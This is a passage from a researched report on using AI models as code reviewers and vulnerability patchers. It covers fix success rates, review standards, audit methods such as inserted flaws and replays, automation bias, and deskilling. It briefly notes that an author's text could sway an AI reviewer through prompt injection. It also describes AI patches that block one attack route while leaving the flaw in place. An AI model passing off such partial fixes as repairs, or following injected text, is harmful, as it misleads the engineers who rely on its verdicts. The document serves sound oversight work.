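The models produced clean fixes 31% of the time when they received only correct information about the flaw and how to fix it, and 15% of the time when that information was wrong. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile because they blocked a route to the dangerous code without removing the danger. In Spring AI, for example, both models often filtered certain characters from a user's input before it reached an unsafe component, when the correct fix was to replace the component with a restricted one.

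The security company Trail of Bits, which runs a patching project with OpenAI, called 1Password's 26% figure misleading in September 2026. It objected that 1Password had selected difficult flaws, and that the rate of clean fixes ranged from 3% to 60% from flaw to flaw. Two prompts, which produced 22% of the data, contained instructions to apply the wrong fix. In 36% of the data, the models could not build or run the code. Both models also used their default reasoning settings, not the highest available.

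Trail of Bits then reanalysed the 3,067 patches from attempts in which the models could run code and had not been told to apply the wrong fix. Of these, 2,634 (86%) blocked the attack that 1Password had supplied. This is an upper limit on the success rate in those attempts because, as Trail of Bits agrees, blocking the attack does not prove a complete repair. A patch can still leave another route open.

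The 26% and 86% figures measure different things, because the first mixes normal working conditions with deliberately bad ones and the second includes incomplete repairs as successes. Only 31% of patches were clean even with correct guidance, so bad instructions do not explain most of the failures. The 31% figure probably still includes attempts in which the model could not test its work.

Grading errors add more uncertainty. The models that graded the patches agreed with human reviewers on the exact outcome in only 65.9% of the cases that people checked. Some grades penalised intended changes in behaviour, and others were too generous. The official Linux fix contained a small error, which 248 of the generated patches repeated, and the automated grader flagged it in only 24 of them.

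Other tests suggest that AI can fix somewhat more than half of a broader range of flaws. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026), a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, cites a benchmark of 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. The best agent fixed 59% of them, and 67 were not fixed by any agent. Results are improving quickly. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that the best agents correctly fixed about 45 of 63 vulnerabilities in early 2026, compared with 33 for an agent from 2025.

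People also make mistakes when fixing vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits examined developers' first attempts to fix 2,265 vulnerabilities that its engineers had reported, and 12.5% did not fully resolve the problem. These developers knew their software and had detailed reports, so the figure is not directly comparable with the AI results. In one case, an AI agent and a human maintainer separately fixed the same flaw in freenginx, a web server, and both introduced the same crash. A human reviewing an AI's fix may therefore miss what the AI overlooked.

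Trail of Bits has had better results with agents that write patches under an engineer's direction. By mid-September 2026, open-source maintainers had decided on 186 pull requests from its project with OpenAI and merged 126. They accepted 91 of the 126 without any visible revision to the security fix. Trail of Bits later found at least 15 bugs that its patches had introduced, but no exploitable vulnerabilities. Engineers checked the patches before submission, so these results support using agents to draft fixes, but not letting agents merge them alone.

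Running the code is a stronger check than reading it. Trail of Bits recommends a test that fails on the vulnerable code and passes on the repaired code, followed by a test of at least one other route to the same failure. The agent should also check that normal behaviour still works, and treat a test that did not run properly as inconclusive. Anthropic gave 1Password similar advice and recommended keeping experts as the final reviewers for now. Reviewing patches can take a lot of the experts' time. Wheeler quotes the 1Password researchers' argument that judging a complex patch often requires as much understanding as writing one.

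For now, an AI should not approve a fix for a complex vulnerability alone. In CRBugBench, AI reviewers were worse at finding bugs in changes that fixed other bugs, so a second AI reviewer cannot adequately replace an expert.

### Whether an AI counts as the second reviewer

Some organisations also have to satisfy outside rules about who reviews code. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a voluntary standard that lets software producers show how they protect their code from tampering. Its highest source-code level, Level 4, requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch, such as the main version of the code. SLSA's *Source* defines a trusted person as "a human who is authorized by the organization to propose and approve changes".

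An AI reviewer therefore cannot be the second reviewer at Level 4. A change written by a person needs approval from another person, and a change written by an AI agent needs review by two people. A team that uses GitHub's new option to count Copilot's approval in place of a second person's would not meet this requirement.

The standard makes an exception for a "trusted robot", automation that an organisation authorises for a specific purpose. For example, an organisation may let a program that updates outside packages merge changes without two reviewers. The heading and examples suggest that this exception is for changes a robot contributes, so it probably does not let an AI approve a person's work. The standard also requires that no one person can alter the robot's identity or code, but it does not address whether an author's text could influence the robot's verdict, as in prompt injection.

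The lower levels do not require two reviewers. Level 3 requires an organisation to enforce and document its own technical controls, which could include an AI review. The two-person rule was controversial within SLSA's own community even before AI approvals became common, and SLSA had previously postponed it (SLSA, 2025).

Other standards have their own rules, so a company that handles payment cards, for example, also has to check PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard.

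### Choosing what to delegate

The evidence supports four criteria for letting an AI approve a change alone: how much harm an error could do, whether the team could reverse it, how well the AI has handled similar changes, and whether a flaw would be visible in the change itself. The table assumes that the AI has a good record with each kind of change and applies the other three criteria to some common changes.

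| Change | Possible harm | Reversible | Flaw visible in the change | AI approval alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformat internal code | Low | Yes | Usually | Reasonable |
| Remove unused internal code | Moderate | Usually | Often | Reasonable, with tests |
| Edit a permission setting | High | Not if data leaks | Often not | No |
| Fix a complex vulnerability | High | Not after an attack | Often not | No |
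| Change how the pipeline handles secrets | High | Not if secrets leak | Often not | No |

The harm a change can do depends on what the code does, so the size of the change is a poor measure of its risk. A one-line edit can open a customer database to strangers, and an edit that touches thousands of lines may only adjust spacing. Meta's exclusion of financial-reporting code follows this principle, because it applies however safe an edit looks.

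Reversing a change may not undo the harm it caused. Meta's gradual releases and quick rollbacks limit the damage from a crash or a wrong result, but a rollback cannot recover a stolen password or remove a faulty library from computers that have already downloaded it. A waiting period before the merge, like the one for RADAR's automated changes, helps only if someone reviews the change during it.

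A track record should cover one narrow kind of change, as Meta's runbook records do, and it has to be long enough. If a runbook has merged 300 changes without an incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as about 1.3% by the Wilson interval. At RADAR's highest daily cap of 2,000 changes, that is about 25 incidents a day. A team should raise the cap gradually as evidence accumulates. The record also counts only the errors that someone noticed, so a runbook with no known incidents may still have introduced vulnerabilities.

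Whether the changed lines would reveal a flaw matters because AI and human reviewers both tend to miss flaws that depend on code elsewhere, as CRBugBench and the study by Paul and colleagues showed. Sending a change that may contain such a flaw to a person therefore helps only if that person has time to examine the surrounding code.

A change should meet all four criteria before an AI can approve it alone. For example, an AI's clean record of deleting unused code is not a reason to trust it with a login system.

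## Auditing the system once it is running

When an AI reviewer misses a flaw, the change merges with no visible sign that anything went wrong. The team may learn about the flaw months later from a bug bounty hunter or an attacker, or may never learn about it.

A low number of incidents is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer is good. In the earlier invented example, 20 of 10,000 changes contained a flaw, and the reviewer missed eight of them. Suppose each missed flaw has a one in ten chance of being discovered within a year. This reviewer would have a 43% chance of finishing the year with no known misses. A reviewer that never reported anything would miss all 20 flaws and still have a 12% chance of doing so. One year of incident data therefore isn't enough to tell the two apart reliably.

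Incident counts also miss some harm that people do notice. Adams and colleagues note that engineers at Meta may fix a fault without declaring an incident. When several changes merge close together, it can also be hard to tell which one caused the problem. Adams and colleagues leave the rate of escaped defects to future research.

### Re-reading a random sample

A team can pick approved changes at random and have security engineers read them again. NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), draft guidance on secure development from the US standards institute, similarly recommends that software producers keep reviewing, analysing or testing their code for vulnerabilities that earlier checks missed.

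Suppose the engineers re-read 300 approved changes and find no flaws. If *p* is the true share of approved changes that contain a flaw, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

Up to about 1% of the approved changes could therefore contain a flaw, which is roughly twelve times the 0.08% in the invented example. (A handy shortcut is to divide three by the sample size. The Wilson interval gives a more cautious 1.3%.)

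Engineers therefore can't tell a good reviewer from a poor one by random sampling alone. If the reviewer in the example approved everything, 0.2% of its approvals would contain a flaw, and a sample of 300 would still contain no flaws 54% of the time. For the reviewer that catches 60% of flaws, the sample would contain none 78% of the time. To tell the two apart reliably, the engineers would have to re-read several thousand changes. At 15 minutes each, 300 changes take 75 hours and 4,000 take 1,000 hours.

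The arithmetic also holds only if the engineers notice every flaw in the changes they re-read. If they notice only half, the upper bound after 300 clean changes doubles to about 2%. They are especially likely to miss flaws that depend on code outside the change, and AI reviewers often miss these flaws too.

A team can find more flaws in the same hours by sampling some groups of changes more heavily, such as edits to permissions, or changes the reviewer approved without opening any files. If 2% of the changes in such a group contain a flaw, 300 re-reads should turn up about six. The team still needs to sample some changes from every other group, or it won't find out if it chose the wrong groups to focus on. Random samples also work better for abuse filters when abuse is common. If 5% of the items a filter passes are abusive, a sample of 300 will contain about 15 abusive items.

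### Inserting known flaws

Auditors who check a random sample of changes spend most of their effort reading harmless ones. A team can instead write flawed changes itself and count how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 24 of 40, the Wilson interval for its recall is 45% to 74%, regardless of how rare flaws are in ordinary work.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, who proposed such tests for Airbnb, add that the team doesn't have to trace which change introduced a flaw, because it already knows. The main effort is writing realistic flaws. If each one takes an engineer half a day, 40 take 20 working days.

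The team must also make sure that no inserted flaw reaches users. A technical block on merging the test changes is safer than relying on someone to remember not to merge them, especially if the AI reviewer can approve changes. Someone should keep a private list of the test changes and confirm afterwards that all are gone. If a pipeline releases code automatically, the team can run the test in an isolated copy of it.

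Many airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way. Bombs and guns are so rare in luggage that screeners seldom learn whether they would spot one, and people are worse at detecting things that rarely appear. Threat image projection is software that adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real bag. A screener's hit rate is the share of these added images that they detect. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport and cites earlier studies with rates of about 80% and 90%. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they return to work if their hit rate falls below a minimum.

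The projected images may also help screeners stay alert, because they make threats less rare and give frequent feedback. An AI reviewer that receives no further training doesn't benefit in this way, so inserted flaws only measure its performance.

The accuracy of the airport tests depends on how realistic their images are. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images, and 34% looked artificial in some specific way or showed an unrealistic scenario. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, and in others a gun lay where no attacker would hide it. The share was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% for those projected onto bags. Among the bag images, the threat tended to be easier to see in the unrealistic ones. The 88% hit rate may therefore overstate how often screeners would detect a well-hidden weapon.

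Artificial flaws in code can mislead in the same way. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on hardware designs, found that testing with artificial bugs concealed misses, and recommends using real defects where possible. A team can base its inserted flaws on real ones, but it will still insert only the kinds of flaw it has thought of.

The changes meant to be harmless in a test need checking too. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested CrossAudit, a system in which one company's model checks work written by another company's model. In two of the studies, some of CrossAudit's apparent false alarms had flagged real defects that Dong had accidentally put in items meant to be clean.

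### Replaying past vulnerabilities

A team that has built a test set from its own past vulnerabilities, as Airbnb did, can rerun its reviewer on them at any time. Setting up the cases takes the most work, and later runs are cheap. Reviewing 40 cases would cost about $120 at the price Yang and colleagues paid for reviews by Claude Opus 5.

Because scores vary from run to run, one run is not enough to detect a small change. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri ran each configuration once and now recommend averaging several runs. They suggest using whole-repository searches for quick experiments with prompts, and saving the pull request cases to measure how well the reviewer catches flaws before code is merged.

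A replay set also loses value if engineers keep adjusting the prompt until the reviewer passes it, because the score can then rise without the reviewer getting better at finding new flaws. The team should set some cases aside for a final check and add new ones as it finds them. Even a fresh set contains only flaws that somebody has discovered. Pull request cases chosen by Airbnb's method also leave out flaws created over several changes, although its repository searches can include them.

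### Tracing an escaped vulnerability

When a vulnerability turns up in released code, the team can look for the change that introduced it and examine the review that let it through, if the records are good enough. CrossAudit, for example, logs every call to a model and issues for each approval a receipt identifying the exact code it examined, the version of its instructions and all its findings. EN 304 223, the December 2025 AI security standard from the European standards body ETSI, requires organisations that run AI systems to log system and user actions so that they can investigate incidents.

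The right remedy depends on where the review failed.

| What the record shows | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| The review never finished | Make the gate block unfinished reviews |
| The reviewer did not open the relevant files | Change the prompt to require a wider search |
| The reviewer read the code but did not notice the flaw | Supply more information, try another model or send such changes to a person |
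| The reviewer described the flaw but approved the change | Change the rule that turns findings into a verdict |
| The reviewer reported the flaw, then dropped it in a later round | Keep each finding open until someone checks the repair |
| A developer closed the comment without fixing the flaw | Require evidence of the repair |

An AI reviewer can describe a flaw and still approve the change. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude models on plausible but wrong patches. Of the reviews that passed a wrong patch, 163 named a specific problem with how the code worked, 21 only hedged and 106 raised no concern. The reviewers may sometimes have decided that the task did not require the missing behaviour. Clearer requirements or a stricter approval rule might fix this kind of failure even if a stronger model does not.

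The investigation should cover every version of the pull request. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) found that when a review lasts several rounds, models often stop tracking partly fixed defects because they focus on newer changes and discussion.

Tracing each missed flaw to the review that should have caught it takes an engineer's time, and a flaw that several changes created together may not trace to any single review. A NIST draft, which the agency planned to finish by March 31, 2026, recommends recording the root causes of problems that reviews and tests uncover and using them to improve the process.

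Recall calculated from known escapes is also only an upper limit, because any undiscovered misses would lower it. Suppose the reviewer in the invented example catches 12 flaws and misses eight, but the team discovers only one of the eight. The team would calculate a recall of 12 out of 13, or 92%, when the true figure is 60%.

### Why a closed comment does not show a repair

Even when the reviewer catches a flaw, the team can lose track of it. Suppose a reviewer points out that an order form accepts quantities of zero or less. The developer reformats the line, and the review tool marks the comment as outdated although the form still accepts those quantities. The developer then blocks negative numbers but forgets zero. A third version fixes the problem completely by moving the check into a shared function. Weeks later, somebody edits that function and the form accepts zero again, but the comment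 stays closed.

In *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, Alenezi (2026) simulated 441 such histories using small Python programs with 12 kinds of problem. He ran hidden tests on every version to determine whether the problem was still there, and it was in 631 of the 1,284 versions he assessed. He then compared several ways of deciding whether a problem was fixed.

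| Evidence of a repair | Remaining problems wrongly marked as fixed | Returning problems detected |
|---|---|---|
| The commented line has changed | 73% | 5% |
| The reviewer's example passes once | 48% | 0% |
| The reviewer's example still passes after later changes | 37% | 45% |
| Three tests pass once | 30% | 0% |
| Three tests still pass after later changes | 11% | 80% |

A method that stops checking after the first success will miss any problem that returns. Repeating the tests catches such a problem only if they cover all of it, and the reviewer's own example often didn't. In another experiment, AI agents wrote three tests for each problem after seeing only the review comment and the original code. Judged against a separate set of tests, this method wrongly marked 13% of remaining problems as fixed and detected 88% of problems that returned.

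The percentages aren't estimates of how often this happens in real projects, because Alenezi designed the partial fixes to pass the reviewer's example and chose the mix of histories himself. But the study shows why the number of closed comments is a poor measure of repairs. Beko, a company he cites, reported that developers resolved 73.8% of its automated review comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) examined 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers and, according to Alenezi, also relied on whether the discussion was marked as resolved. OpenAI's count of comments followed by a code change has a similar weakness, since the change may not fix the problem.

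GitHub's Copilot can now resolve comments automatically, but how it decides when to do so is not public. For a security flaw, a team should ask for the before-and-after test that Trail of Bits recommends for patches, and keep it in the project's permanent test suite. NIST recommends such tests to keep previously reported vulnerabilities from returning. Running the tests after every change is simplest. If they are slow, the team can run them only when code they depend on changes, which gave the same answers with 34% fewer test runs in Alenezi's simulation.

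### When to test again or suspend approval

ETSI says developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat their security tests. It also requires developers and operators to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. A stronger model can make a particular reviewer worse. When Dong replaced CrossAudit's usual model with a stronger one from another company, the share of faulty programs it blocked over eight readings fell from 30.0% to 3.6%. False alarms also fell, from 16.0% to 3.3%. The stronger model raised concerns about more of the faulty programs but rated few of those concerns serious enough to block them. The two models ran with different sampling settings, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference.

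Suppliers make some updates without the customer's knowledge. Airbnb's study used model names without a dated version, so the supplier could have changed the models behind them. Pereira and colleagues give a similar warning about the commercial reviewer they tested. A team should therefore regularly retest the system on some known flaws, even if the team itself has changed nothing. ETSI likewise recommends monitoring for sudden and gradual changes in behaviour.

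After any change to an AI reviewer's prompt, a team needs to measure both recall and false alarms. Dong added one sentence to CrossAudit's instructions, telling it to look for problems that the visible tests did not cover, and the number of faulty programs it flagged rose from 10 to 25 out of 56. In a larger comparison, the same sentence raised recall by 31 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 21. ETSI recommends logging changes to prompts and other settings, which helps the team work out which edit caused a change in results.

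A reviewer's record on one kind of code may not apply to another. Pereira and colleagues' 174 checked tasks came from only 11 Python projects, and 63 came from one of them, the web framework Django. A good score on those tasks is little reason to trust the reviewer with a payment system written in another language. NIST recommends re-evaluating outside software components before using them in a substantially different way, and the same precaution makes sense for an AI reviewer.

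A few escapes close together may be a coincidence. A team that normally discovers one a quarter will, by chance, discover three or more in about 8% of quarters, or roughly once every three years, and four or more about once in 13 years. The team should decide in advance how many escapes will trigger a new test and how many will suspend approvals. It should act sooner if the escapes have the same cause. For example, two similar permission flaws in one service are a good reason to stop the AI from approving permission changes while engineers investigate.

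The team can suspend the reviewer partially, either by removing its power to approve while keeping its comments or by suspending it for only one kind of change, as Meta can with RADAR. ETSI also recommends being able to restore a known good state, which for a reviewer means keeping the previous model and prompt available. If a new version proves faulty, going back to the old one protects only future changes, so the team also has to find every change the faulty version approved and review it again.

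## Keeping people able to catch what the AI misses

When an AI reviewer overlooks a flaw, a human reviewer may still catch it. In CRBugBench, people had caught many of the bugs that the best agent missed, but they had read the code without seeing that agent's comments. A person who works alongside an AI reviewer every day may do worse, for two reasons.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's errors and to overlook what it does not flag. It can affect even a person's first review with an AI. Deskilling is the loss of unaided ability after a machine takes over a task, and it would take months or years. Hiding the AI's comments would remove their influence at once but would not bring back a lost skill.

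### Reviewing with the AI's comments in view

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct experiment on automation bias in code review. The researchers planted 48 problems in small Java and Python programs and had 29 developers with professional experience review them. The developers did 24 reviews from scratch, 24 starting from a review written by GPT-4, and 24 starting from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote this third kind of review but told the developers that an AI had produced it. All three groups covered the same programs.

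| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems reported (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| All problems reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more problems, but the extra ones were mostly minor. They found no more of the planted problems, which two outside developers rated as more severe. They also saved no time, since they had to read the AI's comments and check them against the code. (The differences in time and confidence were too small to rule out chance.)

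Developers reported 50% of the planted problems both with and without GPT-4's reviews, but those given the reviews added very little to them. The reviews already contained 42% of the problems on average. If the developers had kept those and found half of the rest, as they did when working alone, they would have reported about 71%. The problems GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people too, which could explain part of the shortfall. But the developers also concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had commented on, while those who worked alone spread their comments more widely.

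The experiment is small, and Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that it may lack the statistical power to detect real effects. They estimate that the odds of finding a planted problem are about the same with GPT-4's review as without it, but the standard error implies a 95% interval that runs from half the odds to double. A developer who would find a problem half the time alone might therefore find it from 33% to 66% of the time with the AI's help. About 70% of the planted problems concerned maintainability, and the longest program had 528 lines. GPT-4 is also far behind current models. The results with the perfect review give some idea of the effect a better model would have. Developers accepted nearly everything in that review and still took no less time.

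Other people's comments can also usefully direct a reviewer's attention. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment with 85 participants in which existing review comments helped people find certain kinds of bugs they would otherwise have missed.

Being told that an AI wrote the code seems to affect reviewers differently from seeing an AI's opinion of it. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but labels attributed parts of it to an AI. Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer where it was complex, but their eye movements were no more thorough. This counts somewhat against Monperrus's claim that people approve AI-written code with little scrutiny. However, the researchers did not measure how many faults participants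 found, and a label saying that an AI wrote the code invites suspicion rather than the trust that a review with no findings invites.

### Fixing and writing code with an AI's help

Automation bias could also lead developers to accept AI repairs that do not work. Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, have designed an experiment to measure this. Developers repair vulnerable Python programs, half of them with an AI assistant and half without. They can run one set of tests as often as they like, and a hidden set then checks for other ways to exploit the same flaw. The researchers are looking for "fake fixes", which pass the visible tests of normal behaviour but leave the program vulnerable, and they expect to find more of these when developers use AI.

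So far they have results only from a pilot with eight doctoral students, who used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Secure, working repairs | 7 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Fake fixes | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Ran out of time (20 minutes) | 5 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mean time | 15.6 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The pilot's results go against the hypothesis, but the sample is too small to be conclusive. There were no fake fixes in 16 attempts, yet the Wilson interval still includes true rates of up to 19%. The students' comments are less reassuring than their scores. They said they understood little about the databases and vulnerabilities involved, so they trusted the assistant and barely checked its answers, which works only when the assistant is right. The full study is planned to include 60 freelance developers and a longer time limit.

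In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave 76 freelance developers a password-storage task. In three of the four conditions, a chat assistant was set up to recommend MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly. The researchers tried security prompts, warnings about insecure AI suggestions, and published guidelines on password storage. All of these made developers more aware of security, but 32% of those who were told about the insecure recommendations still accepted a weak solution and believed it was secure, often saying they were confident in it.

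Developers did much better in a related study where they could choose their own AI tools. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, assigned 80 freelancers to one of four sets of instructions: no special instruction, use an AI tool, store the password securely, or both. Asking for security significantly improved the results, and also asking them to use AI did not weaken the effect. Those who received both instructions wrote more secure code than participants who did not use AI. Many developers ignored security unless asked, as developers had in similar studies before AI assistants became common.

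The two studies are compatible, because people who mostly accept an AI's advice do well when the advice is good, and their over-reliance does visible harm only when it is wrong. Neither study tested code review, but the second suggests that a team should give its human reviewers a specific security task instead of a general caution that the AI can make mistakes. An instruction such as "Check who can call this function" gives a reviewer something to look for even if the AI has reported nothing.

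### Whether unaided skill declines

No published study appears to have followed security reviewers over months or years to see whether their unaided ability declines after they start using AI. The closest long-term evidence comes from security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked language models over ten months. The analysts used the models to interpret technical data and improve their writing but made decisions themselves, and nobody tested what they could do without the models.

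Fan (2026) concludes in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that current measurements cannot show whether AI erodes skill formation across the population. Records of AI use show which tasks people do with it but not whether they could do those tasks alone, and controlled experiments test unaided ability only in narrow settings.

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. A 2025 study at four Polish centres compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after (reviewed in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 19 doctors, who had an average of 28 years' experience,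 found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

The centres in this study were still using the AI, although accounts of the study sometimes imply that they had taken it away. The date of an examination determined whether the doctor had AI assistance, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

The six-point fall is statistically significant, but AI may not have caused it. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after, and the two groups differed in sex and use of sedation. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but others may remain. A detection rate also depends on how many patients have an adenoma, just as the number of flaws a code reviewer reports depends on how many there are. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking.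 The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct study of the question and treats this one as an early signal.

The Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

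| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, so the trial found neither deskilling nor lasting learning. It could have missed a moderate effect, because the 95% interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

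Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because deskilling may be temporary. A doctor who switches between aided and unaided work may search less actively on the unaided days, then recover once the AI is removed. They also cite a three-year study in which unaided detection did not decline after a hospital introduced AI, although doctors may have improved for other reasons.

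If that explanation is right, the Polish study is closer to code review, because few companies will remove an AI reviewer once they have it. Engineers will instead review some changes without its help, perhaps because it timed out or does not cover that repository. Doctors and developers also behaved similarly when using AI. Pedersen and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which doctors' eyes travelled less when they used the AI, and the developers in Tufano's experiment looked mainly where GPT-4 had pointed.

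The size of the effect does not transfer to code review, though. Colonoscopy is a visual search of live video, while finding a missing permission check takes reasoning about code that may be in several files. A doctor also does much the same search in every patient and finds growths in about a quarter of them. A code reviewer sees vulnerabilities far less often, so may have less skill to lose and less practice to maintain it.

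### Learning a skill with AI at hand

AI may affect beginners more by keeping them from learning skills than by eroding skills they already have. Anthropic published a randomised trial on this in January 2026. The participants were 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who knew Python but not Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and half of them could use an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

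The engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had not. They finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The score gap was largest on debugging questions. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, the paper on the trial, also reports that the AI group was weaker at reading code and understanding concepts. A person needs much the same abilities to find a flaw in someone else's change.

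Individual results varied widely around the average. The researchers watched recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 of its members by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
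| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Asked one or two questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as those who worked without AI, while the other 12 averaged 33%. People chose their own approach, and those who asked for explanations may have been more interested or more able, so these scores don't establish that asking for explanations protects learning. Anthropic does not claim that the approach caused the difference.

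The engineers without AI made more errors and had to resolve them alone, which Anthropic thinks is how they learned to debug. An AI reviewer that immediately explains every mistake could remove the same kind of practice. But the trial tested people minutes after they first used a library, so it cannot show whether the gap would last. It also included no experienced reviewers.

A test with logic puzzles weakly supports the same idea. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved puzzles alone, then with AI available to some of them, then alone again. Their scores rose by 1.95 points without AI, 1.66 when asking the AI was expensive and 1.32 when it was cheap. The difference between no AI and cheap AI was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

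### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers of industrial plants automate whatever they can and leave the rest to human operators. The remaining tasks tend to be the difficult ones. Operators must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. Automation can therefore demand more skill from operators while giving them less chance to practise, because the machine does the routine work.

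She also warned that the problem could stay hidden for a generation, because the first supervisors of an automated plant had run it by hand. The plant was "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes this passage and applies it to security staff.

Part of this describes code review well. Meta's RADAR merges the changes least likely to cause trouble and leaves the rest to people. An AI reviewer that works well also leaves fewer flaws for the person who reads after it. In the earlier invented example, 20 of 10,000 changes contained a flaw and the AI caught 12. An engineer who reads 20 changes a week would see a flawed change about every 25 weeks without the AI, and about every 62 weeks once the AI had removed those 12. The engineer would get very little practice at spotting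 flaws, and the remaining flaws would be ones the AI could not find.

Other parts fit code review less well. A plant operator may have only minutes to take over from a failing machine, while a code reviewer can usually take an hour, run the code or ask a colleague. Meta's engineers also still have plenty to do, because the backlog is so large that work remains even after the AI takes some reviews off their hands.

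Routine review may also have been a poor way to practice finding vulnerabilities. Few review comments concern security. In Paul and colleagues' study, developers who had done more reviews were, if anything, less likely to catch a security defect, so doing more reviews probably does not build this skill by itself. Reviewers who approve a vulnerable change also usually hear nothing about it, which makes it hard to learn from the mistake. If routine review does teach little about security, a team that hands its easy reviews to an AI loses less security training than Bainbridge's argument implies. The larger loss may be general familiarity with the code, which helps people notice when something is wrong.

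Her warning about the next generation of reviewers is the hardest to dismiss. Today's senior reviewers learned by writing and debugging code, but agents now write much of it. It is unknown whether their successors will develop the same judgement by supervising agents.

### The case that AI will make people better

One hope is that AI will take over tedious work and leave experts more time for difficult problems. Some security staff say this is already happening. Boughton and Reid surveyed 58 cybersecurity professionals for *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations*, and 84% said that AI had succeeded in reducing irrelevant alerts. One analyst described moving from routine work to analysing complex behaviour. The survey concerned older kinds of machine learning, not language models, and recruited mostly through LinkedIn. It recorded people's beliefs about their work and did not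 measure whether they caught more attacks.

AI might also teach junior engineers, as Monperrus expects, since they can ask it to explain unfamiliar code at any hour. The best quiz scores in Anthropic's trial came from people who used the assistant this way, though there were only two of them. But in the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors improved with AI and did not clearly keep the improvement.

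Entry-level jobs could become more demanding and more interesting. In *Why This is the Year Roles Start to Re-Platform*, an opinion article for the security association ISC2, Kessel predicts that newcomers will stop filtering alerts and start supervising models, checking their output and running simulations. More than 70% of respondents to an ISC2 survey expected AI to create demand for more strategic and specialised roles. Kessel also argues that AI is taking away the work through which juniors used to learn, and that employers will need formal apprenticeships to replace it. Checking a model's output requires judgement that beginners have not yet developed.

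Many practitioners worry about relying too much on language models. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security operations at 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Their usual complaint is false alarms, but as they hand more work to language models, they have begun to worry more about attacks that everyone misses. Most would not use these models for core decisions such as detecting attacks or analysing incidents, but they expected to adopt them more widely because they felt competition left them little choice.

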